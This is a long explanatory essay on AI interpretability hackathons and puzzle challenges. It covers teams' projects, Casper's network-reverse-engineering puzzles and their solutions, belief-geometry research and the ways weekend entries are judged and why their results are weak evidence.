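Amir Sarid and five teammates from Israel chose Connect Four because people already know how to play it perfectly using fairly simple rules. They trained a network to play the game and tested whether its internal activity reflected those rules. They used TCAV, a published technique that looks for a direction in a network's activity that separates examples with a human concept from examples without it. The team reported finding both simple and complex concepts from the strategy, and said the findings helped them play better against the network. Knowing the right answer in advance helps when testing an interpretability method. But a network can contain information about a rule without using it to choose moves, and beating the network in a few friendly games is weak evidence about whether it uses the rule. Nanda liked the idea but thought the team had not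 got very far with it.

Several of the same people returned in January in a team of nine, three over the organisers' limit, and studied soft prompts. Normally a user instructs a language model in words, and the model turns each token into an embedding. Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues explain in *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature* that soft prompting skips the words and trains the embeddings directly until the model does the task.

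The team trained soft prompts for the same task several times and got a different result each time. They then mixed the results by taking weighted averages. For example, a quarter of (2, 0) plus three quarters of (0, 4) gives (0.5, 3). The mixtures did the task about as well as the originals. The team concluded that the working prompts for a task form a convex set, meaning that every point on a straight line between two members also belongs to the set.

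If this is right, anyone with two working soft prompts can produce any number of others without further training. But testing some mixtures cannot prove it, because mixtures between those tested might fail. The result also does not show what a soft prompt means. Bailey and colleagues found that soft prompts occupy different regions of the embedding space from ordinary language, so interpreting one by its nearest words may be misleading.

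### The 40 entries by type

The table sorts all the entries from the two weekends by main aim. The sorting is based on the titles and short descriptions in the organisers' summaries and in the public lists, which are Apart Research's *The Interpretability Hackathon* for November and Alignment Jam's event page for January. A circuit search is any attempt to work out how a model does one particular task, and a test of a published method applies an existing technique to a new model or problem.

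| Type | November 2022 | January 2023 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of a published method | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Circuit search | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Neuron study | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Tool or demo | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| New metric | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Replication | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Other or unclear | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| All entries | 25 | 15 | 40 |

The counts are approximate. Some entries could go in two rows, such as a November project on neurons and attention heads that respond to sentence structure. Others have titles that reveal little about the project, like "War is 15% conflic, 15% DragonMagazine". The November list also shows only 24 titles for its 25 entries.

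The first row includes the Connect Four and soft-prompt projects, a November check of a method for editing facts in a model, and *TraCR-Supported Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). In that paper, Kran and colleagues used a program to compile written code into a transformer, then compared it with a transformer trained on the same task.

The circuit searches include the pronoun and backup-head projects, as well as some on tiny models that the teams trained themselves. In *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists*, Bagiński and Kolly trained a single-layer transformer to sort lists and found that it searches the unsorted list for tokens greater than the current one.

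Lo's *Automated Identification of Potential Feature Neurons* automated part of what Miller and Neo did by hand. She kept neurons whose 20 most activating texts had similar meanings, then swapped in related words to see whether each neuron responded to the meaning or just to one word.

Some teams built modest, practical tools. Heimersheim and Ng built a web page that draws standard interpretability plots (*Trafo Mech Int on the web!*) and uploaded it almost 19 hours before the deadline. Levoso, González and Lonsberry extended Nanda's neuron viewer to show a whole layer at once (*Interactive Layerscope*), because they had not known which neuron to look at first.

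One of the new metrics measured sparsity, roughly how few of a layer's units are active at a time, and its author found that sparsity in GPT-2 rises towards the middle layers and falls towards the end. In one of the two replications, a participant fed a small model a random sequence twice and looked for induction heads, which find the earlier copy of a token and attend to the token that followed it. In the other, Mathwin searched a different version of GPT-2 Small for the circuit behind the Mary and John sentences. The entries outside the six types include Poupart's *Iterative summarization interpretability*, an experiment on what remains when a network summarises its own summaries.

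Two replications out of 40 is surprisingly few, since repeating a published experiment is probably the most realistic project for a beginner in a weekend, and the starter code made it easy. But participants scored one another partly on novelty, where a replication is unlikely to do well.

How much a team can finish depends heavily on the model it studies. In a weekend, two people can hope to explain all of a one-layer transformer trained on a single task, while a team that studies GPT-2 usually explains one component or produces a rough map of the model.

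Even a tiny model does not guarantee an answer. In *Algorithmic bit-wise boolean task on a transformer*, Mitelut, Scheurer and colleagues trained small transformers on simple logical operations and described clear patterns in the models' activity. Another participant pointed out that the team had not ablated anything, so their explanation remained a guess. In the network that Kran and colleagues trained, the attention in the first three layers looked redundant, but they had not removed it to check either. One judge thought that fully reverse-engineering that network was probably too much for a weekend and suggested starting with a smaller one.

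## Sprints built around a puzzle, a theory or a company's tool

A team that picks its own subject, as Miller and Neo did, may have found one that happened to suit its methods. Having somebody else pick the subject mostly removes this doubt. If that person also knows the right answer, the team can check its own against it.

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, posed two mechanistic interpretability puzzles in February 2023. He thought people in the field were mostly studying models and tasks on which their methods were likely to succeed, which he called "streetlight interpretability". For each puzzle he invented a rule that sorts inputs into two classes, trained a small network to follow it, and published the network but not the rule. To win, an entrant had to recover the rule and explain, with evidence, how the network worked. Casper reports in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability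 Challenges* that he and Neel Nanda eventually donated $1,500 in prize money to a charity of the winners' choice.

The winners were Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn, who took both puzzles to a London jam site for the April 2023 Alignment Jam.

### The image puzzle

The first network sorts small pictures of handwritten digits into class 0 or class 1. Casper gave a few hints, including that the rule was simple and that a particular picture of a "1" might help.

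The network's last layer before the output has 200 neurons, so each picture produces a list of 200 numbers. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023) started with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which such lists differ most. When they plotted the pictures along the top two directions, the points formed a V, with class 0 at the corner and class 1 along both arms. There seemed to be two separate ways for a picture to end up in class 1.

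For each neuron, they then generated the picture that would activate it most. Many of these looked like a "1", and many others looked like a photographic negative of a "1". The hint picture was at the far end of one arm of the plot. The picture at the far end of the other arm was a "0", which didn't help, but a negative of the hint picture fitted that arm perfectly.

To turn this into a rule, they needed a way to measure similarity. After some trial and error, they subtracted 0.5 from every pixel of the hint picture and took the dot product of the result and the new picture. A high score means the new picture resembles the hint, and a low score means it resembles the negative. Pictures with scores in a middle band belong to class 0. This rule gave the same label as the network for 96.2% of pictures. The network itself matched Casper's rule on only 95.6% of test pictures, so they did not expect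 a better simple rule to exist.

Casper's actual rule uses a distance instead. It adds up the differences between a picture and the hint picture, ignoring their signs, and assigns class 1 if the total is small or large and class 0 if it is in between. This is nearly the same rule. If every pixel *c* of the hint picture is either 0 or 1, and every pixel *x* of the other picture is between 0 and 1, then:

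Σ|*x* − *c*| = Σ*c* − 2 Σ*x*(*c* − 0.5)

The last sum is the solvers' score, so the distance falls steadily as the score rises. For example, if the hint picture had three pixels, (1, 0, 0), its negative, (0, 1, 1), would have a score of −1. The formula would give a distance of 1 + 2 = 3, which is correct because all three pixels differ. The match is only approximate for real digits because they have some grey pixels at the edges of the strokes.

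Heimersheim and Hobbhahn submitted an early version at the end of the weekend, and Heimersheim added the tests of the mechanism afterwards. They proposed that 48 of the 200 neurons detect the "1", 31 detect its negative and the other 121 do nothing. Testing this by setting the detectors to zero failed because the negative detectors normally contribute less than zero when they detect nothing, so zeroing them pushed almost every picture into class 1. Heimersheim instead ablated neurons by setting each one to the lowest activity it reached on any picture. Ablating the 31 negative detectors then reduced performance to chance on pictures resembling the negative, while ablating the 48 detectors of the "1" barely affected those pictures. The reverse held for pictures resembling the "1".

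The most demanding test was causal scrubbing, which swaps activity between inputs that an explanation treats as equivalent. For example, if a neuron only detects the "1", swapping its activity between two pictures without that shape should not change the label. Heimersheim made all the swaps the explanation permitted at once, and 93% to 94% of the labels stayed the same, leaving about 6% of the network's behaviour unexplained.

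Casper confirmed the rule and called the result a clear win for mechanistic interpretability, but he regretted the picture hint because it let someone else find the rule by playing with the model, without looking inside it. A correct rule alone is therefore weak evidence that a team has understood the network.

### The number puzzle

The second network is a one-layer transformer that takes two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and outputs 0 or 1. Casper trained it on half of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it classifies 98.6% of all the pairs correctly.

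Heimersheim and Hobbhahn tried several methods that did not help, including patching attention and ablating neurons. They made progress when they fixed each attention head to its average behaviour, as they describe in a follow-up post, also called *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. The simplified network still agreed with the original on 92.9% of pairs, so attention did not seem to matter much. It was also far easier to analyse, because the MLP's input was now just the sum of a contribution from each number.

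Only two directions in that activity mattered much. Each works as a filter with a threshold, and the network outputs 1 if both exceed their thresholds. The MLP does little more than combine the two filters. When the two researchers made all the swaps this explanation permitted in the full network, performance stayed at about 94%.

They did not find Casper's rule. They argued that nobody could read it from the weights, because the network had mostly memorised its training pairs in compressed form and interpolated the rest. Four lists of 114 numbers were enough to reproduce 91.5% of its answers. Casper later published the rule, which calculates a score from the first number *x* and the second number *y*:

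- Add 3 if *x*² is less than 200√*y*.
- Subtract 2 if *y*² is less than 600√*x*.
- Round *x*^1.5 down to a whole number, divide it by 8, add the remainder to the score and subtract 5.
- Add 5.5 if *y* is less than 133 − *x* and the score so far is below −3.

The answer is 0 if the final score is negative and 1 otherwise. For *x* = 40 and *y* = 64, neither of the first two conditions holds, the remainder is 4 and the score is −1, so the answer is 0. For *y* = 65, the first condition holds, the score rises to 2 and the answer becomes 1. Probably no one could recover these particular steps from a network that had learned the answers some other way.

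Casper declared the puzzle solved "with an asterisk". He could have insisted on the rule, but he thought the explanation was too thorough to turn down. The winners, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, did not see the missing rule as a loss, because the aim was to explain the network and they had explained most of it. Casper took the result as evidence against the hope that trained networks contain neat programs, and against "microscope AI", the idea that people could learn about the world by studying a model's insides. The three largely agreed about this network and disagreed mainly about how useful such explanations would be elsewhere.

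The pair, who described themselves as "two somewhat experienced researchers", took about 24 working hours to basically solve each puzzle. Heimersheim then spent a couple more days on tests and writing. Several other people who contacted Casper had become stuck on one or both puzzles, so beginners should not expect the same result from a weekend.

### A second explanation of the same network

Rick Goldstein had spent about two and a half weeks on the number puzzle before he entered the July 2023 Alignment Jam. He thought the network had a coherent method. For a given first number, the answer changes at most twice as the second number increases. For example, when the first number is 40, the answer is 0 for second numbers up to 64 and 1 from 65 on. Goldstein suggested that the network stores the approximate points where the answer changes and compares the second number with them.

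At the sprint, Goldstein tried to build a network that works this way by setting a transformer's weights by hand, without any training (*Embedding and Transformer Synthesis*, 2023). On Friday he found that his original idea misclassified some pairs because he had overlooked a distinction. Once he added it, the handmade transformer reproduced Casper's rule on every pair.

This proves that a transformer can follow the rule this way, but not that Casper's network does. Goldstein therefore compared the two networks with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the answer from a weighted sum of the internal activity. After the attention layer, a probe predicted 85.2% of the original network's outputs but only 75.5% of the handmade one's, which made him slightly less confident in his explanation. He then rearranged a few signs inside the handmade network, and the figure rose to 84.0%. Because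 the score can change that much between two networks built on the same idea, it is not a very good test of whether the trained network uses that idea.

His better evidence came from the trained network itself. In *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge 2* (Goldstein, 2023), he repeated the experiment of fixing all the attention heads to their averages and got the same 92.9% agreement. When he let one of the eight heads vary normally, agreement rose to 97.1%, and with a second head it reached 98.9%. Those two heads accounted for most of the errors in Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's simplified network, although the two researchers had expected basically random noise in the attention. Goldstein also picked four of the 1,024 MLP neurons, and their combined output matched the network's answer 98.7% of the time.

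Casper also found this convincing, and said the two projects had produced "fairly different pictures for the same process". Comparing them with the published rule could not show which was closer to the truth, because the network had not learned the rule exactly. The earlier explanation had scored about 94% on its swap tests despite missing something real about attention, so a high score on such a test does not rule out a better explanation.

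### A theory that predicts a shape

Teams at the June 2024 computational mechanics hackathon worked from a theory that predicts what a network's internal activity should look like. It came from physics, where researchers wanted to know how well anyone can predict a chaotic system and what information about its past the prediction requires.

Suppose a machine prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit (0 or 1), and repeats this forever. Someone who starts reading in the middle sees a 1. It could be the fixed 1 or a random digit, and the fixed 1 is twice as likely, so the reader should assign probability 2/3 to the next digit being random. If the next digit is also a 1, it must be the random one, and the reader now knows where the machine is in its cycle. If it is a 0, two positions are still possible and equally likely.

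Shai and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* that a transformer trained only to predict the next token keeps track of these beliefs. A belief about three possible positions consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The theory predicts which points occur. For a slightly more complicated process called Mess3, they form a fractal, a shape whose pattern repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

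The researchers trained a four-layer transformer on text from that process. They then used linear regression to find the weighted sums of its 64 activity values that best matched the predicted beliefs. Plotting these sums produced a very similar fractal. Because a regression can find patterns by luck, they also ran it after shuffling which belief belonged to which text, and it put every point at the centre of the triangle. The detailed fractal was also missing early in training, so the shape does not come from the regression alone.

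The result is surprising because different beliefs can lead to the same prediction for the next token. In the example above, a reader who has seen 1 and then 0 should expect 0 or 1 with equal probability, and so should a reader who knows that the random digit is next. But the two readers should make different predictions about later tokens. The transformer's activity preserved this kind of difference even though it was trained only to predict the next token.

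The method requires the researcher to know the process in advance to calculate the beliefs. Lu and Bowman (2024), in *Unsupervised Recovery of Hidden Markov Models from Transformers with Evolutionary Algorithms*, tried to recover the process from the network without this knowledge. They guessed the settings of the process, calculated the beliefs it would produce and measured how well a regression could recover those beliefs from the network. An evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the best guesses and varies them, then searched for a better fit. The fit improved smoothly towards a peak near the true settings, and the search approximately recovered the original process.

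The entry won first prize, and its result is easy to check because the true settings are known. But the team searched within a family of processes defined by a few settings. Nobody could write down such a family for ordinary English, so the method is still far from working on a real language model.

Other winning teams tested how far the theory extends. One found that the original result also holds for recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time. This supports a central claim of the theory, which is about prediction in general and doesn't depend on the transformer's design. Another team built a transformer by hand for a process that outputs two random bits and then a third indicating whether they differ. Like Goldstein's network, it shows that a solution exists, but not that training would find it. A fourth winning project studied how limited capacity affects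 a model's beliefs.

Adam Shai and Paul Riechers founded the research organisation Simplex to develop the theory, and the event brought in people to test it. Simplex wrote in 2025 that the quality of the entries had surprised its team. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) have since made the theory more precise in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, by working out what attention alone can calculate. Attention adds up separate contributions from earlier tokens, so the theory now predicts a different shape from the full fractal straight after the first attention layer. The experiments matched this prediction well, though not perfectly.

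The process with the two random bits came up again at a 2025 physics-themed sprint that Apart Research ran with two partners. At Riechers's suggestion, *Constrained Belief Updates and Geometric Structures* studied how a transformer represents its beliefs about that process.

### Tools from Goodfire and models from Martian

In the podcast interview *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* (Filan, 2024), Shai said there was no rigorous benchmark for sparse autoencoders because researchers lacked a model whose correct features they knew. The November 2024 sprint with Goodfire, whose tools rely on sparse autoencoders, had the same problem.

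Earlier that year Goodfire had released a web interface for the open model Llama 3, which it described in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. Each feature that a sparse autoencoder finds corresponds to a direction in the model's activity. A user steers the model by turning a feature up or down, which changes the activity along that direction. If a feature's direction were (0, 1, 1), for example, turning it up by 2 would change an activity of (1, 0, 3) to (1, 2, 5). At the sprint, teams could look for useful features, change them and measure the effect. AISIG listed Nanda and Tom McGrath, who co-founded Google DeepMind's interpretability team, as the experts.

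Having the features ready saves a weekend team a lot of work, but the team has no equivalent of Casper's hidden rule to check its results against. If a model starts talking like a pirate when somebody turns up a feature, the feature clearly affects pirate talk, but it may affect other things too. How well the steering worked is also partly a matter of taste. For its own tests, Goodfire had another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score the steered replies from 0 to 10 for coherence and relevance to the task, as Balsam, McGrath and colleagues (2025) explain in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*.

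A more useful check is to compare steering with prompting the model to behave differently. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, a week-long project independent of the sprint, did this with Goodfire's software and found prompting cheaper and more reliable. For the largest model, having a language model choose the features also worked better than Goodfire's automatic method. The project's author called it a proof of concept, so the exact numbers matter less than the comparison, which a sprint team could make in an afternoon.

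Entries have become harder to rerun because Goodfire has since deprecated its demo interface and the accompanying API, so code that relied on them may need rewriting. People can still run similar experiments without the company's service by using the sparse autoencoders for two Llama models that Balsam and colleagues released in January 2025. A team that had studied GPT-2 with TransformerLens would not have this problem, because it could keep copies of the model and the library.

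The sponsor's benefit is fairly clear. Apart Research tells potential partners that hackathons let them see new ideas and meet promising people with little effort, and gives putting Goodfire's tools "to the test" as an example. Two days before the event, Ho (2024) invited readers of *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* to try Goodfire's platform and mentioned that the company was hiring. Participants who spend a weekend with one company's tool can find its bugs and unexpected uses, but they have little time to test whether a rival tool or a simple prompt would have done better.

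The 2025 sprint with Martian was about model routers. A team can check a router's decision by sending the same query to every model and comparing the answers, but explaining the decision is harder. A router might send a question to an expensive model because the question is difficult, or only because it contains a word that often appears in difficult questions. A team could distinguish these by adding such words to easy questions, then patching the router's activity to see which part responds. This would be useful to a company like Martian because a router that relies on wording will sometimes waste money on easy questions and send hard ones to a weak model.

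### Puzzles without a deadline

People can also work on puzzles outside a sprint. When Casper called for future challenges to be less toy-like, a commenter objected that small problems are accessible to more people, quick to work on and good for trying immature methods. Casper replied that the field had been relatively unproductive partly because it relied on toy problems. The commenter's argument is stronger for teaching, since a beginner needs a problem small enough to finish.

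Acelas designed three transformer puzzles for practice, with answers scored automatically by a website. Entrants submit either a labelling rule or a file of model weights, depending on the puzzle, and the score depends on how closely the submission matches held-out test data. Entrants get quick feedback without a judge, but the automatic scoring cannot assess a written explanation of the mechanism.

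The trading firm Jane Street published a puzzle network that was much larger but easier to analyze exactly, because all its inputs and weights were whole numbers. The firm's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes how one solver treated the neurons as points in a diagram and merged those that served the same function. For example, he could replace two neurons in a layer with one if they received exactly the same input. Ordinary trained networks rarely allow such exact simplifications.

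The closest thing to a regular sprint is Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a series of monthly challenges from a university research group. Each comes with the weights of a small trained network and a starter notebook, much like what a team receives on a Friday evening. One network counts the different symbols in a sequence of ten, and another finds the largest number in a list. The solver already knows the task, unlike in Casper's puzzles, and has to work out the network's algorithm. Similar monthly challenges from ARENA inspired the series, which took a break from June to August 2026.

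## How entries are judged and what the judging misses

Casper could check an answer to his puzzles against the rule he had used. Most sprint entries have no such rule to check against, so how they are judged depends on who reads the report, what they look for and how much time they have.

### Star ratings from other participants

In January 2023 Alignment Jam asked participants to give one another's entries one to five stars on five criteria:

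- ML safety: how well the team argues that its result helps people to understand or align neural networks
- Mechanistic interpretability: how informative the result is for specialists, for example because it includes a new method
- Novelty: whether the result is new and surprising
- Generality: whether the team tested its idea on more than one or two prompts
- Reproducibility: whether other people could easily repeat the work, ideally by running a well-documented code repository

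Expert judges then chose four winners, using the star ratings as a guide. Nanda and Kran made the final choice in November 2022, and Nanda made it in January. Apart Research received 217 reviews in November, each rating an entry on five criteria, which averages nearly nine reviews per entry and about three per participant.

Some entries had far fewer reviews. The January comparison of a compiled and a trained transformer by Kran and colleagues received four, so a single reviewer could move a score by a quarter of a star just by giving one star more. The entry came first on ML safety, with 3.75 stars, and on novelty, with 4.5, but it was not among the four winners. (Kran was also hosting the event, which may be why.)

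Participants had a conflict of interest, since they were scoring their rivals for the same prizes. Many were also new to the subject. A beginner can tell whether a report is clear, but will find it hard to tell whether a result is new to the field or only new to them. Reviewers gave stars for reproducibility based on whether they expected the experiments to work a second time, without having to run them.

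Generality was the criterion closest to a test of whether a finding would last. Nanda picked the "an" neuron entry as a winner even though the finding had little generality at the end of the weekend, because the central experiment used one pair of prompts.

### Three scores and a public rubric

Apart later shortened the list to three criteria for its Agent Security Hackathon: progress on the safety of AI agents, progress on AI safety in general, and method. The method criterion covered whether the code was available for review and whether the results were likely to generalise.

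By September 2026, judges were scoring each project from one to five on impact and innovation (how much the work would matter if it succeeded), quality of execution, and presentation, according to Schipper's account of the AI Incident Response Sprint. Apart publishes the rubric in advance. A 3 means "solid hackathon work", which a competent team should manage in a weekend. Apart expects at most 5% to 10% of projects to earn a 5 on any of the three criteria.

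Judges also write a critique, which Apart passes on to the team without the judge's name. Apart aims to send every team a critique, but it can do so only if each judge files the reviews assigned to them.

In 2022, two of the judges' five ratings were about whether to believe the result. Now only one of their three scores is about this, and another is about how well the team writes.

The scoring criteria also vary between events. For the April 2026 biosecurity sprint, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues listed novelty, impact, rigour and clarity. Reviewers there also had to look for dangerous information before Apart published anything and hold back code that would make misuse easier.

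Splitting the entries among many judges creates a new problem, because some judges are stricter than others. At a sprint on AI safety start-ups, with 11 entries, Apart used a statistical correction for this, a linear mixed-effects model, according to *Can startups be impactful in AI safety*. Such a model treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + quality of the entry + leniency of the judge + chance

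Suppose two judges score three entries and both read entry Y:

| Entry | Judge A | Judge B | Raw average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | – | 4 |
| Y | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Z | – | 3 | 3 |

Judge A gave X a 4 and judge B gave Z a 3, but B may be the harsher judge, because B gave Y one point less than A did. Adding a point to B's scores would raise Z to 4, level with X. A mixed-effects model would apply only part of that correction, since one shared entry is little evidence of how strict a judge is. If the judges had no entries in common, even indirectly through other judges, the model could not distinguish a harsh judge from one who was given weak entries.

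Not every prize is awarded by score. For the June 2026 Global South sprint, Apart reserved three of the six winning places for Latin America, two for Asia-Pacific and one for Africa. *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* includes a table of all 17 sites, which shows that the only entry from Da Nang in Vietnam ranked in the top 5% of 216 but received no recognition. An entry from Cape Town received an honourable mention, although none from that city was in the top 5%. Reserving places by region is a reasonable way to encourage new groups, but it means the winners are not necessarily the six strongest reports.

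### Mistakes that an expert caught

The organisers published Nanda's comments on the eight winning entries from November 2022 and January 2023. The comments are warm, and several open with "Cool project!". They also point out specific mistakes, most of which a beginner would probably miss.

Alex Foote's winning November entry was a program for finding what activates a neuron. It takes a text that strongly activates the neuron and removes words until only the essential ones are left. Then it swaps in other words, suggested by a second language model, to see which changes keep the neuron active. Nanda pointed out that a GPT-2-style model reads from left to right, so a neuron's activity at one word depends only on that word and the ones before it. He called removing or replacing later words "totally meaningless".

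Foote's own example, which looks like a fragment of a figure reference from a scientific article, shows the effect. Five versions of it produced the same activity, 2.90. They start with the same characters and differ only later, so the neuron had probably reached its peak activity before the first difference. The four versions with almost no activity differ nearer the start. The five high-activity versions therefore probably amount to only one piece of evidence about what activates the neuron.

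Miller and Neo had flipped the sign of their neuron's activity and called this ablation. Nanda objected that ablation means setting the activity to zero or, better, to its average or its value on another random text. The difference can change the conclusion. Suppose "an" leads "a" by 3 and the neuron contributes 2 of that. Setting the neuron to zero reduces the lead to 1, so the model still chooses "an". Flipping the sign makes the neuron contribute −2, so the lead becomes −1 and the model switches to "a". A team that flipped the sign would wrongly conclude that the model can't choose "an" without the neuron.

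The same entry contained some circular evidence. Miller and Neo noted that the residual stream closely matched the neuron's input weights on the apple prompt. As Nanda reminded them, a neuron's activity is calculated from that match, so the neuron's high activity already implied it.

He doubted the pronoun circuit's 5% figure because of its denominator. If only three of the ten tokens in a sentence relate to the pronoun, the circuit's 72 pairs of head and position should be compared with 432 pairs rather than 1,440, which gives 17%. Padding the sentence with ten irrelevant words would lower the 5% figure to 2.5% without changing the circuit.

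Nanda would also have chosen a different comparison sentence. Mathwin and Corlouer had replaced "John" with "That person", which removes the name as well as the gender. The circuit will therefore include any component that only detects names, along with those that distinguish "he" from "she". Nanda guessed that a significant part of the circuit was detecting names. Replacing "John" with a woman's name would have kept everything but the gender the same, much as "apple" and "lemon" did for the "an" neuron.

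The neuron descriptions that Michelle Lo had GPT-3 write were too vague. Nanda looked up one of the neurons and found that it responds to the "1" in "Page: 1" in a particular document format, which is far more specific than its description. A vague description is hard to refute because it fits the examples that produced it. If somebody labelled this neuron "numbers", the label would match all its top texts but wrongly predict a response to nearly every number in a new text. A better test is to have someone predict the neuron's activity on unseen text from the description alone.

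Rerunning the code would not have exposed any of these problems, because it could have worked perfectly and produced the same figures again. Finding them took someone who knew how the models process text, what other researchers mean by a term and, in Lo's case, what one particular neuron does. Nanda had compiled the catalogue that Lo took her data from, and few judges will know an entry's data that well.

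All these entries won prizes despite the mistakes. Nanda wrote that he was not sure how compelling he found the soft-prompt project's specific results, but that he was impressed by how much the team had done. A sprint prize is therefore better evidence of a good idea and a capable team than of a correct finding.

### One judge's eight reports

Schipper's account describes the later system in unusual detail. He judged eight of the 234 entries at the September 2026 sprint, which Apart ran with the French AI safety centre CeSIA. He read seven in one long evening and the eighth the next day. Apart's estimate of 20 to 30 minutes per report seemed about right to him, but he worried more that his standards would shift as he read. His is only one judge's account, and the sprint was about responding to AI incidents, not interpretability.

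Before opening any report he wrote down four questions to ask of each:

- Could a stranger pick up something here and use it?
- Can someone outside the project check the central claim?
- Does the team state what its work does not show?
- Did the team read the primary sources, or only coverage of them?

The answers counted only towards execution, so that an attractive layout could not earn credit for method. He also used the rubric to set upper limits on scores. For example, a 3 for execution requires a team to acknowledge its limitations, so a report that didn't could not get a 3 unless he recorded a reason for the exception. He wrote one sentence explaining each score, to compare with later reports that received the same score.

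When he had finished, a short script compared the first four reports with the last four:

| Score | Mean | First four | Last four | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact and innovation | 2.75 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| Execution | 2.38 | 2.25 | 2.50 | 0.25 |
| Presentation | 2.88 | 2.50 | 3.25 | 0.75 |

Schipper concluded that his standard for presentation had dropped by three quarters of a level. The scores alone only weakly support this. The eight presentation scores were one 1, one 2, four 3s and two 4s, and there are 70 ways to divide them into a first and second half of four. In 18 of those, or 26%, the second half averages at least 0.75 higher. The later reports may instead have been a little better written.

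His next step is more persuasive. He went back to the four early reports and compared each with its sentence, rather than adjusting any scores automatically. Two of the scores still seemed right to him, but he thought he had read the other two reports too harshly in the first hour. This is not a blind test either, because he knew by then what he was looking for, but it suggests that a report's place in the pile can affect its score. A correction for lenient judges would miss this, because it assumes that each judge's strictness stays the same all evening.

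The execution scores matter more to anyone who wants to rely on the results. Five of the eight reports scored below 3, Apart's level for competent weekend work, and none scored a 5. Schipper judged that two of the eight "stood up properly", which he considered normal for an event that requires no previous experience. Another judge might have been more generous to teams that forgot to mention their limitations.

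### Why a positive result from two days is weak evidence

A team that finds an effect on Sunday afternoon has usually seen it on only a handful of inputs. A neuron that matters in a sentence about picking apples may be inactive in one about buying them. Testing for this takes hundreds of varied examples, which someone has to write or extract from a large body of text. Miller and Neo extracted theirs, but most likely after the weekend.

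Another reason for caution is that a team may try many things before finding the one it submits. Kran has observed that teams often have no working code, or even an idea, on Sunday morning and then win the top prize with a project they put together before the deadline. Dropping ideas that fail is sensible, but it gives a team more chances to get a convincing result by luck. If each attempt has a 5% chance of looking convincing by luck, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The report will describe only that attempt, so readers will think the experiment worked the first time. Nanda was right to ask Miller and Neo how many things they had tried, though "a" versus "an" was in fact their first.

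Baselines are easy to leave out when time is short. For example, a team might want to know whether a game-playing network represents a human concept, such as a threat to win on the next move. The team records the activity of 128 neurons on 100 board positions and looks for a weighted sum that separates the positions with a threat from those without. Because there are more neurons than positions, it would almost always find one that separates them perfectly, even if it had sorted the positions by tossing a coin. The result is meaningful only if the weighted sum also works on new positions and does better there than one trained on the random sorting.

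In twenty to thirty minutes, a judge can read a report and write feedback, but can rarely get a stranger's notebook running as well. Some other contests do check results this way. At Find Evil!, a 2026 hackathon on AI agents for forensic work, the organiser SANS Institute (2026) received 291 submissions and sent 123 to a final review. Ninety practitioners made 1,775 evaluations in all, and every finalist went through verification again before the winners were announced. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that the company also reproduced every entry on the main leaderboard of Parameter Golf, a contest to train a small language model.

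Parameter Golf was easier to check because every entry was scored by a single number. Rerunning an interpretability notebook can confirm that the patch restored half of the difference, but not that the team interpreted the result correctly. Rerunning would still catch some common mistakes, such as notebook cells that work only in the order someone happened to run them, and it would take little compute for experiments on GPT-2.

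These objections apply much less to counterexamples. In November 2022, Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and two teammates showed that editing one fact in a language model could disturb unrelated sentences in ways a published metric did not detect. A few clear cases are enough to show that a metric can miss something. Most of the prizewinning interpretability entries instead claimed that a neuron or circuit generally does a certain job, which takes far more evidence to support.

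### Are the entries only pilots?

Organizers of student events have also noticed the uneven quality. *College technical AI safety hackathon retrospective* describes an AI safety track that Yixiong's student group added to a large hackathon at Georgia Tech. Sixteen teams submitted projects to the track. Yixiong counted six as solid and called the rest "very noisy", partly because teams could enter the same project in as many tracks as they liked, so some of the ten had probably not been aiming at AI safety. He thought his group could have doubled the number of solid projects by being more present at the venue. Apart did not run the event, but it supported the track and gave a workshop.

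The usual defence is that nobody should read a weekend report as a finished paper. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues call the entries "research MVPs", after the start-up term "minimum viable product". Apart Research's *Blogpost Studio Application*, the form for teams that want to continue, describes the weekend as a chance to try out an idea, with a review of what the team did and why to follow "once the dust settles".

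Professional researchers publish unfinished work as well. Anthropic's interpretability team opened *Circuits Updates* (2024) by asking readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper". The team also suggested reading one set of feature descriptions as a biologist's field notes. The caution was justified in the case of ghost grads, a technique for reviving units in a sparse autoencoder that have stopped responding to anything. The team recommended the technique and reported that it worked significantly better than their earlier method. They have since added a note that their views have changed, referring readers to an update from March, two months later.

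That is a fair model for sprint reports, but it depends on the team having a known record and staying together, which may not be true of a sprint team. Readers of the Anthropic updates know the team's record and can guess how much care went into a preliminary result, and the team was still there in March to correct itself. Sprint teams are often people who met on Friday, and if they disband on Monday, there may be nobody left to add a note.

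Entries are also used in ways that make "it was only a pilot" a weaker excuse. The same application form recommends writing a polished blog post because the community may build on the ideas and participants can use the post to show their research competence. Kran has said that Apart aims for original pilot papers that "can stand on their own". Someone who reads such a paper a year later, under a title worded as a discovery, may not know how the authors spent that weekend.

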